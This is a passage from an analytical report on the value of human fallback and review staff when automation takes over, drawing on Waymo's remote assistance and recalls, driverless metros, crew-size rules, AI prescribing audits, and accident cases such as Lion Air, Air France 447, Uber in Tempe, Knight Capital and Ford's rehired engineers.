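The benchmark for Waymo's crash rate covers average drivers, including people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A taxi firm would keep safer drivers than that, but Waymo says there are no public data good enough to build a benchmark for taxi drivers. A professional would need a crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's figure, which would be hard for anyone because other drivers cause many of the crashes.

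Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, came closest to testing whether automated driving software does better with a driver ready to take over, using early data from San Francisco. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. The researchers thought the samples were too small to show which was safer. The supervised miles also came mostly from an earlier period, so the safety drivers were probably supervising weaker software.

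Waymo's record may not be typical of driverless operations. Cruise also removed its drivers, but it stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so the best data on driverless cars comes from the company that succeeded in running them.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time to assist 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff answer questions the cars send in unclear situations, but do not watch the cars continuously. They can also propose a path, and the software decides whether to follow their advice.

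Waymo's remote assistance workers are based at two centres in the United States and two in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car remotely. If a car cannot continue, a roadside crew may have to fetch it.

How much driving remote staff do is disputed. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that someone who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving, whatever the company calls it. He adds that such an answer contributed to a reported mishap. The crash record therefore reflects the work of both the software and the remote staff, and nobody has published what it would be without the staff.

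Waymo has still removed most of the labour. Keeping seventy remote staff on duty around the clock takes about 12,000 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, which would take human drivers about 270,000 hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. The company was therefore paying for between four and five hours of remote help per 100 hours of driving, plus roadside crews and other support. The entry requirements it lists for remote staff include a driving licence, background checks and drug tests, but not professional driving experience.

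The remote staff are a fallback that the car itself has to call, so they cannot help one that is confidently wrong.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's software treats a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit signals that day. But the requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

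Waymo (2026) told regulators that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose well above the usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help, though not all of these involved dark signals. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars.

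If each of the 829 cars had needed one minute of a person's time every ten minutes, they would have kept 83 people busy without a break, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. On a normal day the cars get stuck at different times, so a small team can cover thousands of them, but in a blackout they all need help at once. This is a common-cause failure of the remote fallback, and a firm that sizes its remote team from average demand will not anticipate it.

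In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue of requests could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived might not have cleared the road. A conventional taxi fleet would have had a driver in every car who could have dealt with the junction ahead.

Waymo responded by reducing its cars' need for help. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have less reason to request help at each traffic light, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an alert. These measures may well cost less than employing more people, but they prepare the company better for another blackout than for other kinds of emergency.

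Crash statistics don't count cars that block a junction for ten minutes unless there is a collision. The blockage is still an operational failure because it delays everyone behind the cars, including ambulances.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

The 82% figure covers only surface streets, and Waymo's most serious recent problems have been on freeways. In April and May 2026, Waymo had 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that the company took its cars off freeways until it could update the software.

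The problem came back, with Waymo recording eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Around the same time, a car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. California's motor vehicle department barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. It called the operation an imminent hazard because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

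Waymo then stopped driving on freeways, which it had been doing in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Two recalls followed, one for closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Both appear to apply to the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal fault with new software, but at the end of November its only remedy for the closed lanes was to stay off freeways.

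None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, but so few incidents are only weak evidence that such incursions are safe. Even if one in five ended in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance that 11 incursions would produce none.

Most drivers know that a row of cones marks a closed lane, and an experienced one would probably have stayed out. These incidents are therefore the best argument in Waymo's record for keeping a person in the car, but they also support restricting where the system operates, which costs far less than putting a driver in every taxi. Bainbridge made a similar exception for processes that can shut down safely and cheaply. However, a restriction helps only after somebody has noticed the problem, which here took 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn.

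All the cars run closely related software, so the whole fleet can make the same mistake about cones on the same night. A single correction can also reach the whole fleet, as it did with the hand signals. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, but no one can retrain them all at once.

### Driverless metros and enclosed track

City metros have run trains with no staff on board since the early 1980s. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) found that such lines could need 30% to 70% fewer staff. The paper's limited data suggested that they were also more reliable than conventional lines.

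The track accounts for much of this. A metro train runs in a tunnel, on a viaduct or behind fences, and shares no junctions with cars. Many driverless lines also have platform doors that keep passengers off the rails. The signalling system monitors every train's position and keeps the trains apart. This design prevents unusual situations and removes the need for most of a street driver's work, which is predicting what other people will do.

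Comparing driverless with staffed lines doesn't isolate the effect of removing drivers, because driverless lines tend to be newer, with newer trains and signals. Comparing the same line before and after conversion keeps the tunnels and stations constant but can still involve other changes. When Paris converted its Line 1 in 2011 and 2012, it had also added platform doors, which would prevent some accidents with or without a driver.

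Driverless trains can still have accidents caused by faults in their own systems. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver might have noticed the train moving the wrong way, but would have had only a few seconds to stop it.

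Metros have moved staff to other roles as well as cutting them. Controllers watch the whole line, and roving staff can reach a stranded train and drive it by hand. Operators have a strong reason to keep roving staff, because a train that stops between stations holds up the trains behind it. The record supports taking the driver out of the cab on enclosed track, but it provides little evidence about running a line with nobody trained to move a train.

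### The dispute over one-person freight crews

Unlike metros, freight trains run on unfenced track, cross public roads, travel long distances through empty country and can be more than two miles long. In the United States, most have two people in the cab, an engineer who drives and a conductor. Railroads have argued for years that they could run trains without the conductor, partly because automatic braking systems now enforce signals and speed limits. Unions answer that the conductor catches mistakes, keeps the engineer alert and can walk back along a broken-down train.

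Pressure for a U.S. federal rule on train crew size grew after July 2013, when an oil train operated by one person was left unattended, ran away and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but admitted it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person crews were safer or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 for lack of evidence. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and in April 2024 the agency issued a rule requiring two people on most trains, with exceptions. Railroads challenged the rule in court.

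The same lack of evidence supported opposite decisions, depending on which side had to prove its case. Few American freight trains ran with one-person crews, so there was little to compare. Even a large trial might not settle the matter. If two-person crews had one serious accident per million train-miles and one-person crews had a rate 20% higher, researchers would need about 430 million train-miles with each kind of crew to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

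The agency's estimate of the rule's cost rested largely on the assumption that railroads would otherwise have kept two people on most trains. In that case, the rule would cost little more than the paperwork for exceptions, but it would also prevent few accidents. The rule would cost more if railroads would otherwise have cut crews, because they would lose the savings on wages, but it would also prevent more accidents. A cost-benefit analysis has to use the same assumption for costs and benefits. Otherwise, it can treat the rule as almost free while counting as a benefit the prevention of accidents that two-person crews would have prevented anyway.

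Some railroads proposed to move conductors off trains instead of dismissing them. Union Pacific wanted conductors to work from trucks and drive out to trains that needed help. Each conductor could serve several trains, and might reach the middle of a long train faster by road than on foot from the cab. But a conductor in a truck could not catch the engineer's mistakes. Accident figures for "one-person crews" under this plan would not show whether helping trains in trouble or checking the engineer had mattered more.

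### One pilot at the controls

Airlines have no comparable record, because large passenger jets fly with at least two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests, with both at the controls for take-off and landing. On long flights this could reduce the crew from three or four pilots to two.

*Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations* (2025), a study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, concluded that, with present cockpits, flights with one pilot at the controls could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two. This is a weaker claim than that they would be more dangerous. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot, a position on which American railroad regulators had wavered when considering crew cuts.

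A second pilot also does work that has little to do with flying the aircraft. They notice if the other pilot falls ill or falls asleep, check what the other has entered into the flight computer, share the work when several things go wrong at once, and watch the instruments while the other uses the toilet.

The proposal moves the resting pilot away from the controls but keeps them on board. Someone who has just woken thinks slowly for a while and doesn't know what the aircraft has been doing, so an emergency in cruise could be well advanced before they were of much use. Airlines that wanted to rely on a resting pilot would need a cockpit that could detect when the pilot at the controls was incapacitated and keep the aircraft safe until the other was ready to take over. That automation would do most of the second pilot's job.

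### Withdrawing review in stages

An operation can also remove people gradually and check the results before each step. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

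About 3/q clean audits are enough to rule out an error rate of q, so n clean audits rule out error rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 audits and 0.6% for 500. Even if the first stage found no errors, as many as three prescriptions in every 100 could still be wrong. A single error raises the limits to about 4.7% and 0.9%.

These limits assume that the physician spots every error. If the physician misses half of them through automation bias or haste, 100 apparently clean cases rule out only error rates above about 6%, and 500 rule out only those above 1.2%. The regulator could test the review by having a second physician judge some of the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

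Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm an error could do. The Utah system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most errors should be mild and reversible. For a drug that could kill, a regulator might want to rule out a serious error rate as high as one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error, so the same 100 and 500 cases would provide little assurance.

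Each later stage also leaves the physician less able to prevent harm. In the first, they can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, they still see every case but can only correct errors afterwards. A weekly sample protects almost no individual patient and is meant to reveal that the system has got worse. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20, and an update raises the error rate to 2%. Each week's sample has a one-in-three chance of containing an error, so finding the first one would take three weeks on average. By then, about 60 patients would have had a wrong prescription.

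Reviewing more patients after every update would shorten that delay, and so would choosing unusual patients instead of picking at random. The first 500 patients may include hardly anyone with a rare skin condition that looks like acne, just as Waymo learned little about closed freeway lanes from millions of ordinary miles.

Chen and Shladover describe how California has licensed driverless cars in similar steps, first with a safety driver, then with remote supervision, and then as a commercial service. In the testing stages, companies had to report their mileage and each time the automation disengaged. In the commercial stage, the motor vehicle department required only crash reports, and companies stopped sending mileage and disengagement data just as the number of cars without drivers began to grow.

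## Accident investigations

Official investigators can often use flight recorders, cameras and computer logs to reconstruct second by second what people were doing when an operation failed, which crash rates don't show. However, most of their reports describe only a case that went wrong, so it is hard to tell which of the crew's actions mattered. In October 2018, two Lion Air crews met the same fault in the same aircraft on successive days and only one crew survived, so their actions can be compared.

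### One aircraft, one fault and two crews

The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX 8, less than three months old. It had two sensors to measure the *angle of attack*, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. An engineer in Bali replaced the left sensor on 28 October, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT). The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly.

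The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, for almost all of both flights. It also set off MCAS, new software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with a trim switch, but MCAS would push the nose down again a few seconds after they released the switch. Neither crew had reason to know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and the training.

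On the evening flight from Bali to Jakarta, the captain knew about the new sensor because he had discussed it with the engineer. When the warnings began, he handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were working. An off-duty Lion Air first officer, qualified on the same type of aircraft, sat in the cockpit's spare seat. As the captain looked down for the emergency handbook, the off-duty pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold back. The captain concluded that the stabiliser was running away, an emergency with a standard procedure, and switched off the electric trim. By then, MCAS had activated 12 times, and the crew had taken about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed normally.

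The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta and got the same warnings. The first officer asked what the problem was and whether the captain wanted to return, but got no answer. The captain asked him to carry out the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, which pilots are supposed to memorise. The first officer did not do them, had trouble finding the checklist, and began reading it about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain first asked. The checklist did not deal with the stabiliser, and the first crew had solved the problem in roughly the time the second crew took to start reading it.

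MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Soon after it first activated, the captain ordered the flaps extended, which stopped it for more than two minutes. The crew did not know that the flaps had stopped it, and retracted them. MCAS then pushed the nose down 21 times in about five minutes, and each time the captain trimmed it back up. He asked the first officer to take over without telling him about the constant trimming. The first officer pulled on the column with a force of up to 103 pounds but used the trim switch too little. About a minute later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

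### What the extra pilot contributed

In March 2019, the South China Morning Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Boeing 737 MAX 8* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the off-duty pilot had diagnosed the fault and told the crew how to switch off the system. *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019) reported that Indonesian investigators confirmed he had been in the cockpit and that they had interviewed him.

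The investigators' final report gives him a smaller part. According to the KNKT, he warned of the dive and suggested returning to Bali, but the captain decided against it. He later watched the flight path, made sure nobody skipped a checklist item and calculated the landing speeds. The captain himself recognised the runaway stabiliser, and the investigators thought his talk with the engineer had helped.

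On this account, the extra pilot's most important contribution was to be looking at the instruments when the captain was not. The first officer was holding the column and might have reported the dive within seconds anyway, so nobody can say whether the flight would have crashed without a third pilot. The two flights also differed in several other ways:

| | 28 October, landed | 29 October, crashed |
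|---|---|---|
| Earlier faults | Captain discussed them with the engineer and told his crew about the new sensor | Cockpit recording contains no discussion of them |
| Who flew | First officer, while the captain worked on the problem | Captain, until the last minute |
| Extra person | Off-duty pilot, throughout | Captain sent for an engineer among the passengers, under four minutes before the end |
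| Air traffic control | Crew declared an urgent problem and got permission to fly straight ahead | Crew declared no emergency and received eight changes of heading |

Someone seems to have answered the second captain's call. The recorder picked up what sounded like the cockpit door, and then the captain asking someone to look at what had happened. Anyone who came in then would have had about three minutes to work out a problem they had not seen develop. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for operators called in by an alarm.

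Experience might also explain the different outcomes, but the KNKT published flying hours and training records only for the crew that crashed. That crew's captain had 6,028 hours and his first officer 5,174, so neither was a beginner. Instructors had repeatedly noted the first officer's difficulties in handling the aircraft, and one had noted a problem with identifying checklists. These problems persisted after further briefings and practice. Better training would probably have helped him more than additional flying hours.

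### A rescue that left the fault in place

After landing in Jakarta, the first captain logged that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He did not log that the stick shaker had activated or that he had had to switch off the electric trim. An engineer cleaned out the air-pressure lines, ran a test and released the aircraft. Nothing in the log pointed to the angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had meant every aircraft to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error kept the alert from working on aircraft without an optional display, including this one.

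The captain also filed an electronic safety report, which did mention the trim running the wrong way. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

The first crew succeeded as a fallback, but that did not protect the next flight. When experienced staff quietly work around a fault, customers are safe that day, and managers may conclude that nothing serious happened. A firm that relies on staff to step in when an automated system fails also needs them to report each incident fully, and needs someone to read the report before the system runs again.

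The second crew mainly lacked information. They did not know about MCAS or what the previous crew had discovered about the trim. They also lacked practice. A first officer who knew the airspeed steps by heart would have been free much earlier to watch what the aircraft was doing.

However, knowing which switch to use may not have been enough. After the crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration told operators about the danger and the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew in another 737 MAX had a false sensor reading and switched off the electric trim. According to the preliminary findings that the KNKT summarises, trimming by hand then did not work, and the aircraft crashed.

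### Relying on pilots instead of a second sensor

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, by pulling back on the column and then trimming. In the simulator, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the stick shaker or the conflicting readings that a faulty sensor would cause at the same time. On that basis, they rated the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

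The rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. A more serious rating would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have shown that a single faulty sensor was enough to cause the failure. Boeing's calculation also left out human error, although the pilots were the safeguard, which amounts to giving them a miss rate of zero in the earlier reliability arithmetic. The KNKT describes three flights on which a false reading set off MCAS, and the crew saved one of them.

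Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome that push with the column. Comparing the sensors would have protected both Lion Air flights from this fault without the pilots having to diagnose it.

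Sagan warned that a backup can encourage people to run an operation closer to its limits. Here the pilots' supposed reliability made it acceptable to leave out a technical safeguard. An organisation that keeps experienced staff as a fallback could make the same mistake and have less protection than it thinks. The remedy is to estimate how often people would fail by testing ordinary staff on the fault with all its confusing side effects.

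### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It carried three qualified pilots. About ten minutes before the trouble began, the captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, went to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls, one with 6,547 hours and one with 2,936.

On Air France 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the French investigators found that inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the flight path.

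According to the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the flight recorders show that the less experienced co-pilot, who was flying, raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague told him several times to descend. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was stalling. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilot kept raising the nose.

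When the automation on Air France Flight 447 handed over control, the co-pilots were awake, licensed and in their seats, and the instruments would soon recover. The main thing they lacked was practice at flying the jet by hand at high altitude. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither had been trained to do this, and that neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

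The crew had plenty of practice of other kinds. Each of the three pilots had made at least six landings and five takeoffs in the previous three months. American rules require three of each, so the crew would have passed a rule that counts landings. Each pilot had also done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. An employer setting a minimum amount of practice for its fallback staff needs to work out what they would face when the system stops, and have them practise that.

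Authority was also unclear. The captain had designated the co-pilot with fewer hours as his relief. The more experienced co-pilot took the controls about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but his colleague took them back almost immediately, and neither announced what he was doing. The more experienced co-pilot had noticed the climb, so it might have helped if he had taken firmer control, though he did not recover from the stall either.

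The stall warning was also misleading. When the aircraft slowed and fell steeply enough, the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the correct response, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Someone who did not already understand the situation could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, and it hit the water less than three minutes after his return. He had not seen how the stall began, so his 11,000 hours of flying experience were of little use. The accident raises a concern about proposals to let one pilot fly the cruise while another rests, because two pilots were awake on this flight and the third still arrived too late.

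### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the car's path.

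The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip. She was looking down towards it as the car approached, and looked up about one second before impact. Travelling at 45 miles an hour, the car covered roughly 110 metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

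The investigators ruled out the operator's experience, knowledge of the system, fatigue and drugs as factors. She didn't need special information or anyone's permission to brake. She was in the seat but wasn't looking. A staffing plan counts such a position as filled even though a person who isn't looking offers no protection.

The investigators called the operator's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. She was distracted throughout the 19-minute trip, so this was not just a case of attention fading after half an hour of watching. The investigators also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly. A camera facing the driver's seat showed where she was looking, and regular review of such recordings could have revealed the habit before anyone died.

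Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have told the operator to put her phone away. The timing does not prove that the cut caused the crash, because each person in a pair can pay less attention than they would alone, as in Cheng's model, where checkers try less hard when someone else is checking.

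As with MCAS, Uber had relied on a person in place of automatic protection. Its system would not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and left that to the operator. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing them. After the crash, it made Volvo's systems available again while its own was driving. It told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, better software would have removed the need for an alert operator in this case, but the operator was there because nobody could yet know which cases the software would get wrong.

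### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Knight updated SMARS in the summer of 2012. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no second technician checked. That server still had old code that was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight had since moved the part that counted how much of the order had been filled, and had not retested the old code afterwards.

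On 1 August the router therefore could not detect when orders had been filled, and it kept trading. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US markets regulator, reports that in 45 minutes the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Nobody checked the installation before Knight Capital's 2012 failure, although comparing the servers could have taken minutes and there was no time pressure. On the day itself, staff lacked information in a form they could use. According to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), the regulator found that the firm had ignored dozens of error messages before the unwanted orders began.

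Knight's staff had far more time than the pilots did, but even if they had found the fault in five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million at the average rate. An automatic limit on the number of orders or amount of money could have stopped the router in seconds. The SEC (2013) concluded that Knight lacked adequate safeguards to limit such risks and had not properly reviewed the controls it did have. Bainbridge's exception applies here because a failure that grows within seconds needs an automatic response.

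People would still have been needed afterwards to find the faulty server and deal with the shares the firm had bought by mistake. Staff who remembered the old code might have done this faster. They might also have warned against leaving that code on the servers, although the regulator did not find that Knight had let such people go.

### The rescues that nobody investigates

Investigators choose cases in which something went wrong, so their reports can show how people fail but not how often. Suppose that in one year pilots meet 10,000 malfunctions that would end in an accident if nobody acted, and that they deal with all but 10. Investigators will write 10 reports, each describing a crew that failed. They would write the same 10 reports if pilots had met only 20 such malfunctions and failed in half of them, even though the failure rate would be one in two instead of one in 1,000.

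The first Lion Air flight shows how easily a rescue can go unreported. The KNKT decided that the flight had been a serious incident, which it was legally required to investigate, but the airline had not treated it as one. Even after the second flight crashed, the investigators' first published report did not mention the third pilot, according to the South China Morning Post.

Boeing's records include flights that accident reports leave out. Between 2001 and 2018, it recorded 30 flights on which the stick shaker went off, including the first Lion Air flight. Twenty-one crews returned to the airport, three diverted to another, and five continued to their destination. Boeing could not determine what the remaining crew decided. These outcomes suggest that pilots usually cope with a false stall warning, but they do not show that pilots would usually cope with MCAS, because on most of these flights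 nothing was pushing the nose down.

A joint working group of the Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry studied how crews use the automation in modern cockpits. Its report, which PARC (2013) delivered to the agency, contains 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The group's 34 members used worldwide data from normal flights as well as from accidents and incidents, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations (NBAA, 2014). *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a slide deck that cites the report, includes the lesson that pilots and air traffic controllers reduce risk "on a regular and ongoing basis". Dealing with problems is therefore part of a pilot's ordinary work, and an airline that removed pilots would have to replace that work as well as the flying.

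*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* reports concern that pilots were losing knowledge and skill. This can happen even when pilots often handle small problems, because that practice does little to prepare them for something like the loss of airspeed readings at 35,000 feet.

Data from normal operations can mislead in the opposite direction, by making staff seem more valuable than they are. If pilots deal with 1,000 malfunctions and 990 of them could safely have waited until after landing, the pilots have prevented at most 10 accidents. Pilots will also have created some of the problems they solve, for example by making a wrong entry in the flight computer. Automatic systems prevent accidents too, such as when emergency braking stops a car whose driver has not seen a pedestrian. A fair estimate of the value of retained staff would count only the failures they prevent that no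 automatic safeguard would have stopped, and subtract the problems they cause.

Few firms have the records to do this. They could start by having staff log every time they override or take over from a system, and having someone else judge what would have happened otherwise in a sample of those cases. The log would need to include cases that ended well, and to record what staff did as well as the symptoms they noticed. The first Lion Air captain logged three symptoms but left out the action that saved the flight.

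## Companies that cut experienced staff and brought them back

Few firms record how often staff intervene in automated systems, so the public evidence that a company regrets losing experienced people is mostly what its executives say afterwards. In the best-known case, Ford executives told reporters in June 2026 that the carmaker had added about 350 veteran engineers over three years, after its automated quality tools performed worse than expected. That same week, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in an influential survey of new cars.

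### What Ford's veterans do

Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly expected that feeding its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality product. According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, he called AI a fantastic tool that was "only as good as the information you use to train it". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* adds that some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems.

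Ford's veteran engineers now run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they look for ways a part could fail before its blueprint reaches a factory. The company calls them internal auditors and has freed them from daily production schedules (Ford, 2026). They also train younger engineers and correct the AI tools.

The veterans in the Ford case work as designers and trainers, although the TTNews headline suggests that they inspect a machine's output. If a veteran sees from a drawing that a bracket will crack after two winters, changing the drawing fixes every car built from it. An inspector at the end of the assembly line would miss the flaw because the bracket would still be intact. The Ford case is therefore weak evidence about checkers and has almost no bearing on fallback staff.

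Ford expanded its automated inspection while it was adding experienced engineers. Its cameras, some of them smartphones, check for faults such as loose hoses and alert an operator before the part moves on. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that the system runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras.

### Whether AI had replaced them

*Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) reported that Ford had fired many of its engineers and replaced them with AI. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) has a similar headline but gives no date or number for any layoffs. The executives' quoted words are milder. Poon said that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers, not that it had dismissed them to make way for software.

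Accounts also differ on where the 350 came from. TTNews reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. GoAuto reports that Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" them. Ford later said it had added them through internal promotions or new talent, according to a statement reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Employees who were promoted had never left, and none of these accounts gives the number who had left and come back.

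Some veterans may have left for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2020 Ford offered early retirement to US salaried staff, hoping to cut 1,400 jobs as part of an $11 billion restructuring, according to Michigan Public (2020). Only people already eligible to retire could accept, so the offer would have removed some of the longest-serving staff. If the returning engineers left that way, their case would support keeping veterans, but it wouldn't show that automating their work had been the mistake.

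### What the quality ranking measures

The survey is JD Power's Initial Quality Study, which counts the problems owners have in their first 90 days with a new car. Ford ranked 16th among mainstream brands in 2023, according to DBusiness' *Ford Tops JD Power Initial Quality Study for First Time Since 2010*, although Ford's announcement gives both 15th and 16th. Ford ranked 10th in 2025 and first in 2026.

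According to JD Power (2026), Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than a year earlier. But the industry average also fell, from 192 to 175, its biggest improvement since 1997. Subtracting the industry's improvement of 17 from Ford's, as in the stock exchange study, leaves 24. Industry-wide causes could therefore account for about two-fifths of Ford's gain. The other three-fifths is still large and needs an explanation specific to Ford.

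The veterans are one of many possible reasons for Ford's improvement. Over the same few years, Ford replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, and put those departments under one executive. It began involving suppliers earlier, which it credits with a 30% fall in problems at vehicle launches in one year. It also started running new software through hundreds of thousands of automated tests. Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day* reports that Ford went from dismantling an engine for inspection about once every three months to doing so daily.

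Software probably explains a good part of the result. Ford's total score was 23 points better than the industry average, and Ford reports that its infotainment, meaning the touchscreen and the functions that run on it, was 11 points better. If those 11 points are also problems per 100 vehicles, infotainment made up nearly half of Ford's lead. Ford attributes the infotainment improvement to better software, and engineers who review hardware designs are unlikely to have produced much of it.

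The AI cameras may also deserve some credit. *Ford introduces artificial intelligence for quality control* reports that one plant fitted an average of 40 oil pumps a month with defective seals in 2023 and recorded no such cases after it introduced the cameras in April 2024. This covers only one defect at one plant, but the public evidence for the veterans' reviews includes nothing as specific as this before-and-after count.

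The timing is also weak evidence that the veterans caused the improvement. Ford still ranked 10th in 2025, after about two years of adding them. Cars take years to develop, so even effective design reviews would take time to show results. But with a delay that long, almost any other change Ford had made since 2023 could equally explain the improvement.

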